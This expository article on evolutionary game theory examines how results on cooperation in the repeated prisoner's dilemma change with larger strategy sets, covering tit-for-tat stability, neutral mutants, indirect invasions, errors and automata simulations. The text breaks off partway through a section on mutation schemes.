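# How results on cooperation change when evolutionary game models allow open-ended strategy spaces

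## Strategies, strategy sets and evolutionary stability

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when those that earn higher payoffs are copied more, whether through biological inheritance or imitation of successful neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, R. C. Lewontin first explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961, and John Maynard Smith introduced the field's central concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in 1972. Much of the work since then concerns why individuals cooperate, giving up some of their own payoff to help others, when those who take help and give nothing back earn more. A model of this problem starts with a list of the strategies individuals may use, and the result can change when the list grows.

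### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the problem, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The entries below are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors score only 1 each, while two cooperators score 3 each. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

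Players have no reason to cooperate if they play the game only once. Repetition can give them a reason, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. After each round of the repeated game, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or 10 rounds at δ = 0.9. Payoffs here are per round, calculated by multiplying the expected total by 1 − δ, so mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1 at any δ.

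Three strategies appear in almost every model. AllC always cooperates and AllD always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against AllD, TFT earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of δ per round. AllD earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 5 − 4δ.

The uncertain ending is essential because if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first round. But García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that this argument assumes players can count the rounds. If players are limited to strategies too simple to recognize the final round, cooperative equilibria may return.

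### The order of strategy sets

A strategy is a function that assigns C or D to every possible history. A history is the list of both players' moves so far, which is empty before round one. There are 4^t possible histories after t rounds, so the full set of strategies is enormous. Modelers usually work with a subset by limiting what a choice may depend on. Each set in the table contains the one above it, and the counts exclude opening moves.

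| Strategy set | What a choice may depend on | Deterministic rules | A member that the set above lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | 2 | (AllC and AllD) |
| Reactive | The opponent's last move | 4 | TFT |
| Memory-one | Both players' last moves | 16 | Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat the last move after earning 5 or 3, otherwise switch |
| Memory-two | The last two rounds | 65,536 | Tit-for-two-tats: defect only after two defections in a row |
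| Finite automata | Which of finitely many internal states the past has led to | Infinitely many | Defect for good after the opponent's second defection, however far apart the two were |
| Computable rules | Anything a program can work out from the history | Infinitely many | Cooperate as long as the opponent has cooperated at least as often as it has defected |
| All functions | The whole history, without limit | More than any infinite list can hold | Rules that no program can carry out |

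All strategies with longer fixed memories fall between memory-two strategies and automata. A memory-n strategy needs one entry for each of the 4^n possible outcomes of the last n rounds (Nowak 2026, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*). A deterministic strategy fills each entry with C or D, which gives 2^(4^n) strategies, or about 18 billion billion at n = 3. A stochastic strategy fills each entry with a probability of cooperating, so even the set of reactive strategies is infinite.

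García and van Veelen report that finite automata are dense in the full set of deterministic strategies, meaning that for any function from histories to moves, some automaton comes arbitrarily close to it. Players reach later rounds with ever smaller probability, so an automaton that matches the function for long enough differs from it only in rounds that contribute little to the expected payoff. A simulation with no cap on the number of states can therefore approximate the full set.

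All of these enlargements let a strategy do more with the same information. Giving strategies new information creates a different game. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it moves. Its choice can then depend on the opponent's code as well as the history. In the ordinary one-round dilemma, there is no history to use, and defection earns more whatever the opponent does. If programs can read each other, however, one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation in a single round, an example of a program equilibrium. Error rates and payoff penalties for complexity also alter the game, since they change what two given strategies earn from each other.

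### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

π(X, Y) is the payoff to strategy X when it plays against Y. Strategy X is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy in the set earns more against X than X does, that is, if π(X, X) ≥ π(Y, X) for every Y in the set. AllD is a Nash equilibrium at any δ, because cooperating with a player who always defects only lowers a player's own payoff.

TFT is a Nash equilibrium, even when the strategy set contains all functions, exactly when δ ≥ 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds. TFT's next move depends only on its opponent's last one, so the opponent only has to plan for when TFT is about to cooperate and when it is about to defect. This leaves three candidates for the best reply. The opponent can cooperate throughout and earn 3 per round, defect throughout and earn 5 − 4δ, or alternate between defection and cooperation, which yields 5, 0, 5,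 0 and so on, or 5/(1 + δ) per round. Constant defection does no better than cooperation once δ reaches 1/2, but for alternation δ must reach 2/3. García and van Veelen turned the same reasoning into an algorithm that finds the best reply to any finite automaton, state by state.

Nash equilibrium asks only that nobody gains by switching. For a population, what matters is how a few newcomers fare. Suppose a small fraction ε switches from X to Y. The X players now earn (1 − ε)π(X, X) + επ(X, Y) on average, and the Y players earn (1 − ε)π(Y, X) + επ(Y, Y). When ε is tiny the first terms decide, and the second terms matter only if the first are equal. So X is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every different Y in the set, either

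π(X, X) > π(Y, X), or π(X, X) = π(Y, X) and π(X, Y) > π(Y, Y).

In the strategy set containing only TFT and AllD, AllD passes this test because it earns 1 against itself, while TFT earns only δ against AllD. TFT also passes whenever δ > 1/2.

X is neutrally stable if it meets the same definition with the last inequality weakened to ≥, so a newcomer can match X but not beat it. Once AllC joins the set, TFT is only neutrally stable, because TFT and AllC always cooperate with each other and with themselves, and both earn 3 in every such pairing. AllC is then a neutral mutant, which selection neither favours nor opposes, so its numbers can drift. García and van Veelen describe how this can lead to an indirect invasion, in which the neutral mutant spreads by chance and another strategy profits from its presence.

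These refinements are needed because there are so many Nash equilibria. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong form of the folk theorem. In the two-player game, sufficiently patient players can reach any "individually rational" payoff in an equilibrium whose threats are credible after every history. A payoff is individually rational if it gives each player at least what that player can guarantee alone, which here is 1, by always defecting. Two players can get 3 each by cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. With the same threat, they can get roughly 2.5 each by taking turns exploiting one another, or 1 each by never cooperating.

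The theorem shows that both cooperation and defection are possible when δ is high, but it gives no reason to expect one over the other in an evolutionary model. It also requires strategies that can carry out the threats. If the strategy set contains only AllC and AllD, defection is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are.

### Selection in infinite and finite populations

Stability conditions describe a population that has already settled. To follow it on the way there, the usual tool is the replicator equation. If x_i is the share of strategy i, f_i its average payoff in the current population and f̄ the average over everyone, then

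dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

Strategies that earn more than the population average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. At δ = 0.9, TFT earns 3 against itself and 0.9 against AllD, while AllD earns 1.4 against TFT and 1 against itself. The two earn the same on average when TFT makes up 1/17 of the population, about 6%. TFT takes over if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below it.

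Under this equation, a population at an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it after a small disturbance, while one at a neutrally stable strategy stays nearby but may not return. Because the equation contains no mutation, a share of zero remains zero, and a strategy the modeler left out can never appear. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) accordingly note in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that the equation's results depend critically on which strategies the modeler considers.

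The replicator equation also assumes an infinite population, in which chance averages out. In a population of N individuals it does not. A common model is the Moran process. At each step one individual, picked with probability proportional to fitness, produces a copy of itself, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. Fitness combines a fixed baseline with the payoff from the game, and the weight on the payoff is the strength of selection. Sooner or later a lone mutant's descendants either disappear or take over the whole population. The chance that they take over is the fixation probability ρ:

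ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{i=1}^{k} g_i/f_i),

where f_i and g_i are the fitness of mutants and residents when there are i mutants. If payoffs make no difference, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. A neutral mutant in a population of 100 thus takes over one time in a hundred, and selection favours a replacement when ρ exceeds that benchmark.

Which of two strategies selection favours can depend on whether the population is infinite or finite. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) analysed TFT against AllD with the payoffs used here. In an infinite population, a rare TFT mutant always loses. In a finite population under weak selection, a single TFT player is more likely than a neutral mutant to replace AllD if the game lasts on average more than 10.5 rounds when N = 3, 6.75 when N = 4, and 3 when N is large. The last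 figure follows from a general result that, in a large population under weak selection, a strategy is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if the share it needs in order to grow under the replicator equation is below one third. TFT meets this condition at δ = 0.9, where it needs a share of only 1/17.

Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a definition of stability for finite populations, under which a single mutant must have lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. At δ = 0.9 and weak selection, AllD fails the second condition against TFT in any population of four or more, although it is evolutionarily stable against TFT in the classical sense. TFT's advantage depends on selection staying weak, since at any fixed strength of selection its chance of replacing AllD falls towards zero as the population grows.

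### What carries over to a larger set

Let A be a strategy set and B a larger set that contains it, and suppose the game has the same payoffs, δ, error rate and observations under both. Then the other strategies in the set do not affect what two strategies earn against each other.

If X can be invaded in a strategy set A, it can also be invaded in any larger set B that contains A. Some Y in A does better than X when Y is rare. Y is also in B, and the four payoffs that determine whether it invades, π(X, X), π(Y, X), π(X, Y) and π(Y, Y), are the same in both sets. This argument also applies to failures of Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and neutral stability, because each definition has a condition that must hold for every Y in the set, so a single exception violates it. It applies to fixation probabilities as well, since these also involve only two strategies at a time. For example,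 AllD invades AllC when they are the only two strategies, so it can also invade AllC in every larger set that contains both.

The converse is false, and TFT at δ = 0.6 is a counterexample. When the only strategies are TFT and AllD, TFT is evolutionarily stable, because it earns 3 against itself while AllD earns 2.6 against it. If AllC is added, TFT is only neutrally stable. If suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent, is also added, it can invade. Against TFT it falls into the alternating pattern and earns 5/1.6 = 3.125, more than the 3 TFT earns against itself. The three-strategy model omitted suspicious tit-for-tat, although it is no more sophisticated than TFT, since both respond only to the opponent's last move.

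Stability results are worth most when they are proved for large strategy sets, because a strategy that is stable in a large set is also stable in every smaller set that includes it. A proof of stability against all opponents therefore covers every restricted model. For example, Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity*, study memory-one players but show that their results for generous strategies hold against opponents with memories of any length.

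Such proofs are feasible because a small set sometimes already contains a best reply to the strategy being tested. No strategy in a larger set can then earn more against it, so a Nash equilibrium in the small set remains one in the larger set. The three plans that settled the case of TFT are an example. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, proved a general version for infinitely repeated games without discounting. Against a strategy that depends only on its opponent's last n moves, some best reply is a deterministic rule that depends only on its own last n moves. This leaves 16 rules to check when n = 2 and at most 256 when n = 3, instead of infinitely many. The method establishes only that a strategy is a Nash equilibrium. It may still lose evolutionary stability in a larger set, which can contain neutral mutants that the small set lacked.

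The rule also covers only whether an invader exists, and how soon one appears depends on the mutation scheme. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, found an example among stochastic memory-one strategies. The strategy cooperates only after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected. AllD would earn more in a population of such players. Yet weak selection favoured this strategy most at intermediate costs of cooperation, because almost any mutant drawn at random does badly against it. The mutants that could beat it make up a vanishingly small part of the strategy set.

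### Why long-run frequencies can move either way

Researchers often want to know how much cooperation occurs over a very long run, as populations move from one strategy to another. If mutations are rare, a population nearly always consists of a single strategy, and each new mutant either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The fixation probabilities and the chance that each mutant arises then determine how much of the time each strategy prevails. Adding a strategy to the set can make it easier for populations to leave cooperation or to reach it, so there is no general rule for whether the addition raises or lowers the amount of cooperation.

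Baek and colleagues computed these frequencies for populations of 100 players who carry out the wrong move 1% of the time. Among the four deterministic reactive strategies, AllD was the most frequent for almost all parameters, with 61.9% of the time in one case. With all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, the result depended on how much cooperating reduced a player's payoff. When the reduction was small, win-stay, lose-shift led with 26.0% and AllD fell to 10.9%. When it was large, AllD led again with 26.6%, against 7.8% for win-stay, lose-shift. Adding stochastic memory-one strategies lowered cooperation when the reduction was small. The larger set included near-copies of win-stay, lose-shift, which could spread because selection opposes them only slightly, and some of them were more vulnerable to AllD.

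García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compared the trio of AllC, AllD and TFT with the set of all strategies that respond to the opponent's last move. Using only the trio overstated cooperation by a modest but noticeable amount, partly because two of the three strategies cooperate with copies of themselves. A population that drifted at random among the three would therefore cooperate two thirds of the time.

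Their other, more dramatic example is a group game in which players may contribute to a common pool, contribute nothing or stay out, and may pay to fine others. With four strategies, where only contributors can punish and only non-contributors can be punished, cooperation is high. It stays high with nine strategies, which let everyone who takes part punish and be punished. With all 24 combinations, which also let those who stay out punish and be punished, cooperation collapses. The right set depends on the situation the game represents. For example, people who skip a hunt can hardly punish hunters who did not contribute if they cannot see who did.

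### Why modelers restrict the set

One reason is tractability. Calculating the payoffs between two memory-one strategies involves a 4 × 4 matrix, and between two memory-two strategies a 16 × 16 matrix. A complete table of fixation probabilities for the 65,536 deterministic memory-two rules would have more than four billion entries. Glynatsi and colleagues add that most longer-memory strategies are hard to interpret even when a computer can handle them.

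The other reason for assuming short memories is that they are plausible. Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which people struggled to recall their partners' past moves, and others in which strategies based only on the previous round described most behaviour well. This is a fair argument for short memories in models of people, though Glynatsi and colleagues cite evidence that people often take more than the last round into account. For other organisms, the review *Game theory in biology* finds it "not obvious" that repeated games of this form correspond to interactions in their daily lives at all.

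Neither reason justifies picking a handful of strategies by intuition. García and Traulsen recommend that a model which admits one strategy should admit every other strategy of the same complexity, with evolution determining which ones matter. They do not object to the three-strategy model itself, but they want it checked against the fuller set. A population can leave cooperation, or return to it, through a strategy that is never common and that no observer would think to include.

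## Tit-for-tat when every history-dependent strategy is allowed

The best-known argument that repetition can sustain cooperation comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton. TFT had won Axelrod's computer tournaments, and in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) they argued that it is also evolutionarily stable if the game is likely enough to continue. Nobody disputes their calculation, but whether it establishes stability is disputed, because that depends on how one defines stability, whether players make mistakes and which other strategies can arise.

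### The two strategies that test tit-for-tat

Two challengers settle whether any strategy can profit in a population of TFT players. One is AllD, which TFT resists once δ reaches 1/2. The other alternates between defection and cooperation, and TFT resists it only once δ reaches 2/3. For payoffs in general, the two conditions are

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Either challenger gains T − R from its first defection. AllD then loses R − P in every later round, while the alternating player loses R − S in the next round and then repeats the cycle. With the payoffs used here, alternation is harder for tit-for-tat to resist because each defection is punished only once. If T were 4 instead of 5, both thresholds would be 1/3.

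Above 2/3, any strategy that ever defects against TFT earns less than 3 per round. Infinitely many strategies never defect against TFT, and they all earn exactly 3. They include AllC, tit-for-two-tats and a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. These strategies differ only in how they respond to defection.

### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

These ties rule out evolutionary stability in Maynard Smith's sense. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein (1984) with the finding that the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy. For pure strategies, which never randomize, the reason is simple. Two players with the same pure strategy X always produce the same sequence of moves. X also prescribes a move for every other history, but two X players never use those moves. Changing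 one of these unused moves gives a different strategy Y that behaves exactly like X whenever the two meet. The payoffs π(X, X), π(X, Y), π(Y, X) and π(Y, Y) are therefore all equal, but the definition requires X to earn strictly more than Y against at least one of the two strategies.

A neutral mutant, which behaves just like everyone else, does no harm on its own. But it can gain an advantage over the common strategy once a third strategy is present, even in small numbers. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) make this argument in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* and conclude that it casts doubt on several of Axelrod's claims.

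In a population of TFT players at δ = 0.9, a few players of tit-for-two-tats can spread if a few others play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. TFT retaliates against the opening defection, after which the two players take turns defecting, and TFT earns 2.37 per round. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second round on, and it earns 2.70. TFT and tit-for-two-tats earn the same against everyone else in this population, so tit-for-two-tats increases in number relative to TFT. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns 2.63 against TFT, less than the 3 that TFT players earn from one another, but tit-for-two-tats keeps its advantage as long as mutation keeps reintroducing suspicious tit-for-tat.

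A similar trap exists for every pure strategy X. With the payoffs used here, one way to build it is as follows.

1. Let Z be a strategy that opens with the move X does not open with. A meeting between X and Z then departs in round one from the path that two X players follow.
2. Let Y be a copy of X with one change. After Z's opening, Y makes the opposite of X's move in round two and cooperates from then on. Y and X never open this way against each other, so Y is a neutral mutant of X.
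3. Let Z defect in round two and choose the rest of its moves by what the opponent did in that round. If the opponent made Y's move, Z cooperates forever. If the opponent made X's move, Z defects forever.
4. From round two on, X earns at most 1 per round against Z. Y earns at least 0 in round two and 3 in every later round. Y therefore does better if 3δ > 1, which holds for any δ above 1/3.

The objection has a limit, because other third strategies favour X over Y. Against AllD, for example, TFT earns 0.90 and tit-for-two-tats only 0.81, because tit-for-two-tats cooperates in the first two rounds. If mutation supplies both AllD and suspicious tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats gains on TFT only if AllD is less than about 3.7 times as common as suspicious tit-for-tat. Which neutral mutant spreads therefore depends on the supply of mutants as well as the payoffs.

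### Four definitions of stability

Much of the disagreement comes from using different definitions of stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* states the four definitions as conditions on payoffs. All four count a strategy X as stable if every other strategy Y earns strictly less against X than X earns against itself. They differ in what they require when some Y earns exactly as much against X as X does.

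| Definition | Additional requirement if Y ties with X against X | TFT at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's collective stability | None | Stable |
| Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability | X earns more against Y than Y earns against itself | Not stable, because of AllC |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition | X earns at least as much as Y against every strategy | Not stable, because of tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat |
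| Bendor and Swistak's condition | X earns at least as much against Y as Y earns against itself | Stable |

Collective stability is the same as Nash equilibrium, and Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak's condition is neutral stability. Their paper *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (1995) uses these distinctions to reconcile Axelrod and Hamilton's result with Boyd and Lorberbaum's. No rare mutant can beat TFT in a population that otherwise contains only TFT, as Axelrod and Hamilton argued, but TFT can still become less common when several mutants are present together, as Boyd and Lorberbaum argued.

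TFT is neutrally stable whenever δ > 2/3. Any strategy that earns as much against TFT as TFT earns against itself must always cooperate with TFT. TFT therefore earns 3 against that strategy, and no pure strategy can earn more than 3 against its own copies. But AllD is also neutrally stable, at every δ, and Bendor and Swistak found infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, so neutral stability gives no reason to expect cooperation over defection.

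### How mistakes restore stability

The impossibility argument depends on how strategies respond to histories that never occur. If players sometimes make the wrong move, every history occurs with some probability, and a mutant that responds differently to any of them earns a different payoff. Boyd himself showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable when there is always some chance of a mistake, provided the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. He called such a strategy a "strong perfect equilibrium" against itself.

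AllD meets the condition. Whatever has happened so far, the best reply to a player who will always defect is to defect.

Ordinary TFT does not meet it. Suppose two TFT players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the victim retaliates, while the offender copies the victim's last move and cooperates. The two then take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. The victim earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which comes to 5/(1 + δ) per round. The victim would earn 3 per round by letting the accident pass. Forgiving pays more whenever δ > 2/3, the same range where TFT resists the alternating strategy. So whenever TFT strictly resists its challengers in error-free play, it is a poor response to itself after a mistake.

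Boyd showed that a modified tit-for-tat, now known as contrite tit-for-tat, satisfies the condition. The strategy keeps track of who is at fault. A player who defects by mistake goes on cooperating and accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, and then both players cooperate again. With the payoffs used here, each part of the rule is worth following if δ > 2/3 and mistakes are rare. The victim earns 5 by retaliating and would earn 3 by forgiving, with the same future either way. The offender earns 0 for one round and 3 per round afterwards, which is better than earning 1 per round by continuing to defect. A player who defects on purpose gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next.

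Lorberbaum and colleagues argued in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) that the impossibility result may be a "mathematical technicality" that requires players to be implausibly perfect. In their model, a player's probability of cooperating always lies between e and 1 − e, with 0 < e < 1/2. They proved that an evolutionarily stable strategy must be a Nash equilibrium and must use one of the two extreme probabilities after every history. When e is small enough, exactly three strategies that remember one round are evolutionarily stable. These are noisy versions of AllD, of win-stay, lose-shift, and of a strategy they call Grudge, which cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated.

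TFT is missing from the list, and the two cooperative strategies on it sustain less cooperation than they seem to. In a long game, Grudge players mostly defect, because one mistake ends their cooperation and only two simultaneous mistakes restore it. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly, but it needs payoffs that make defection only mildly tempting. A player who defects once against it and then follows it again earns 5 and then 1, instead of 3 in each round. With the payoffs used here, this deviation earns more than cooperating at any δ below 1, but with T = 4 it does so only at δ below 1/2.

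Stability also depends on whether players move at the same time or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares the two cases. When moves are simultaneous and mistakes are rare, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. When players take turns and remember one round, every stable cooperative strategy has to randomize after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable.

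Even when mistakes break a tie between two strategies, selection may only weakly favor one over the other. A mutant that departs from the common strategy only after two particular mistakes in a row will rarely behave differently. If each mistake has a 1% chance, the two occur together in about one in 10,000 pairs of rounds. In a population of 1,000, chance outweighs so small a disadvantage, and the mutant drifts almost as freely as a neutral one. Mistakes can therefore make a strategy evolutionarily stable in an infinite population while leaving a finite population with many near-neutral ways to change.

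### Why every equilibrium has an exit

When a strategy is neutrally stable, neutral mutants may drift in and out without further effect, or one may spread far enough to give another strategy an advantage it lacked before. Matthijs van Veelen distinguished these cases in *But some neutrally stable strategies are more neutrally stable than others*, where he defined robustness against indirect invasions. A strategy has this property if no chain of neutral mutants ever gives a further mutant an advantage. He proved that such a strategy and its neutral mutants together form a set to which the replicator equation returns a population after a small disturbance, so drift within the set would be harmless.

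García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a neutral mutant can enter a population at any equilibrium and give a second mutant a selective advantage. The theorem requires a large enough continuation probability and a one-round game in which individual and collective interests conflict. It also requires error-free play, because Boyd found stable strategies for games with errors. An earlier version, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), adds that there are generally such paths out of equilibrium both toward more cooperation and toward less.

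The reason is again that strategies prescribe responses to histories that don't occur in equilibrium, and mutants can change these responses without losing payoff. A cooperative population must be ready to punish defectors. As long as nobody defects, a mutant that wouldn't punish does equally well, and once such mutants are common, a defector can gain by exploiting them. A population that cooperates less than fully can also be invaded by more cooperative strategies. A neutral mutant may be ready to cooperate after a signal that no one yet sends. Once these mutants are common, a strategy that sends the signal can gain by starting cooperation. The theorem needs a high δ because the future must matter enough for the later gains to outweigh the payoff lost by sending the signal.

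The second mutant gains an advantage because the neutral mutant has become more common, so this argument, unlike Boyd and Lorberbaum's, does not require several rare strategies to appear at once. But the neutral mutant's spread depends on chance, and in an infinite population without mutation it would not happen at all.

### From tit-for-tat to defection

The standard route out of cooperation runs from TFT through its neutral mutant AllC, whose share drifts by chance, to AllD. (A small cost for TFT's greater complexity would turn this drift into steady selection for AllC.) Let c be the share of AllC and 1 − c the share of TFT. At δ = 0.9 a rare AllD player earns 5 against AllC and 1.4 against TFT, which makes

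5c + 1.4(1 − c) = 1.4 + 3.6c

on average. This exceeds 3 when c is above 4/9, or about 44%. For other values of δ the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ). It never exceeds one half, so making the game longer gives only limited protection.

Above 44%, AllD gains ground, but that alone does not carry it to a takeover. AllD players do more damage to AllC than to TFT, so as they spread, they remove the players they exploit most. The replicator equation makes it possible to say when the invasion succeeds. Let a be the number of AllC players for each TFT player and d the number of AllD players for each TFT player. Along any path,

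d = 16 − 2a + K·a^(−1/9),

where the starting point determines the constant K. As AllC declines, a falls toward zero. If K is positive, d then grows without limit and AllD takes over. If K is negative, d returns to zero and TFT wins. When AllD starts out rare, K is positive only if a is above 8, which means that AllC must make up more than 8/9 of the population, or about 89%.

If AllC starts at between 44% and 89% of the population, AllD spreads at first and then collapses. When AllC starts at 50%, AllD peaks at less than 3%. When AllC starts at 80%, AllD reaches about 79% before TFT drives it out, and almost no AllC players remain. A failed invasion thus removes the AllC players, the neutral mutants that made it possible. In small populations, AllD can still take over by chance while it is temporarily common. In simulations with 20 players, García and Traulsen found that the population spends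 a significant amount of time in mixtures of TFT and AllC, where such a takeover can happen.

### From defection to cooperation

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the route out of AllD begins with suspicious tit-for-tat. This strategy defects against AllD and against its own copies, so it is a neutral mutant of AllD, but unlike AllD it returns cooperation. A third strategy can benefit from this by cooperating in the first two rounds and then copying the opponent's last move. The table gives the row player's payoff per round at δ = 0.9.

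| | AllD | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Two-cooperation opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 1 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3.20 |
| Two-cooperation opener | 0.81 | 2.70 | 3 |

The opener loses the first round against suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects. In the second round the opener cooperates again, suspicious tit-for-tat copies the opener's first move, and both cooperate from then on. If s is the share of suspicious tit-for-tat in the population, a rare opener earns 0.81 + 1.89s, while everyone else earns 1. The opener therefore earns more than the others when s exceeds about 10%.

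As the opener spreads, suspicious tit-for-tat grows relative to AllD because it earns much more from the opener than AllD does, and this increases the opener's advantage. Under the replicator equation, AllD disappears. The opener does not take over completely, because suspicious tit-for-tat earns 3.20 against openers, while openers earn only 3 against one another. The population settles at roughly 89% openers and 11% suspicious tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of about 2.97, close to that of full cooperation.

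Drift therefore has to raise the first mutant's share much less on the way up, where 10% is enough, than on the way down, where AllD starts to grow at 44% and is sure of winning only at 89%. These figures apply to only two of many routes, and they change with the payoffs. At δ = 0.75 and T = 4, the second mutant starts to gain when the first reaches 26% on the way up and 56% on the way down. The difference still fits a conclusion of the 2010 version of *In and out of equilibrium* that the nature of indirect invasions keeps populations somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, although no equilibrium lasts.

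### Simulations with automata of unlimited size

The theorem shows that exits exist, but mutation might take impossibly long to reach them in such a large strategy set. García and van Veelen therefore simulated populations of finite automata with no limit on the number of states. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the method in detail.

In each generation, the players meet in random pairs for a game with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and δ = 0.75, which gives four rounds on average. The program then fills the whole next generation by drawing parents with probability proportional to their payoffs (the Wright–Fisher process). Each new individual mutates with probability 0.0001. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the move a state prescribes or redirects a transition between states. Repeated mutations can turn any automaton into any other. The program balances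 additions against deletions so that the automata do not keep growing and slow it down. Runs typically start with AllD.

With populations of 512 and 1,024, average payoffs rise and fall in cycles of cooperation and defection. Showing that indirect invasions drive these cycles is harder, because new mutants constantly enter and most soon vanish. The study describes a population by the smallest number of strategies that together make up at least 90% of it. A population with 65% A, 30% B and 5% C counts as a mixture of A and B, and the brief appearance of a rare mutant does not count as a change.

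The program next checks whether a strategy that fills 90% of the population is a Nash equilibrium. It first reduces each automaton to its smallest equivalent form, so that two encodings of AllD are not counted as separate strategies. It then computes a best reply to the automaton and compares the reply's payoff with the automaton's payoff against itself. In large populations, nearly all the single strategies that prevailed were Nash equilibria. The method cannot check mixtures, so it gives only a lower bound on the time spent in equilibrium.

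A departure counts as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants spread and then a mutant with a strict advantage spreads. A chain of several neutral mutants counts once. If a mutant with a disadvantage spreads instead, the departure is counted separately. By this count, indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500 individuals and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

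The high share of indirect invasions is mostly to be expected. By definition, no single mutant has an advantage against a Nash equilibrium, so a population can leave one only through a neutral mutant or against the direction of selection. Leaving against selection becomes rarer as populations grow and chance matters less. The more informative finding is that ordinary, undirected mutations keep moving populations out of equilibria, toward both more and less cooperation, in an unlimited strategy set.

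Whether a simulation shows cooperation collapsing and returning depends partly on how long it runs. In 1987 Axelrod evolved populations of 20 strategies for at most 150 generations. Each strategy remembered three rounds and was coded as a string of 70 moves. He found many strategies resembling TFT and also saw cooperation collapse and return. David Fogel (1993) evolved automata with up to eight states, mostly for 200 generations and never for more than 1,000. Cooperation emerged from defection, but the runs were too short to show whether it would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren (1991) ran some simulations for 90,000 generations and found cycles. A short run that ends in cooperation may have stopped partway through a cycle.

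### Whether smarter strategies would end the cycles

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also concludes that cooperation will collapse however smart the strategies are, and that mutation matters more for the level of cooperation than the strategies' sophistication does.

The paper supports the first conclusion by noting that automata, programs with more memory, and Turing machines (an idealized model of any computer program) all generate subsets of the full strategy set. That argument is incomplete, because a subset may lack the mutants that allow a population to leave TFT. For example, TFT has no neutral mutants in a set that contains only TFT and AllD.

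The conclusion holds for programs for a different reason. Anyone with a program for a strategy can write another that behaves the same way except after some chosen history. Any set that permits such edits therefore contains the neutral mutants the theorem needs, and using a more powerful programming language does not remove them. The conclusion does not extend to forms of intelligence that change the game itself, for example by letting players inspect one another's code before they move.

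*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) provides evidence that mutation is important. It compares two mutation schemes for the eight deterministic strategies that consist of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Each strategy has a three-digit code, with 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, so AllC is 000, TFT is 001 and AllD is 111. In the uniform scheme, a mutant is equally likely to be any of the other seven strategies. In the bitwise scheme, a mutation changes one digit, so each strategy has only three possible mutants.

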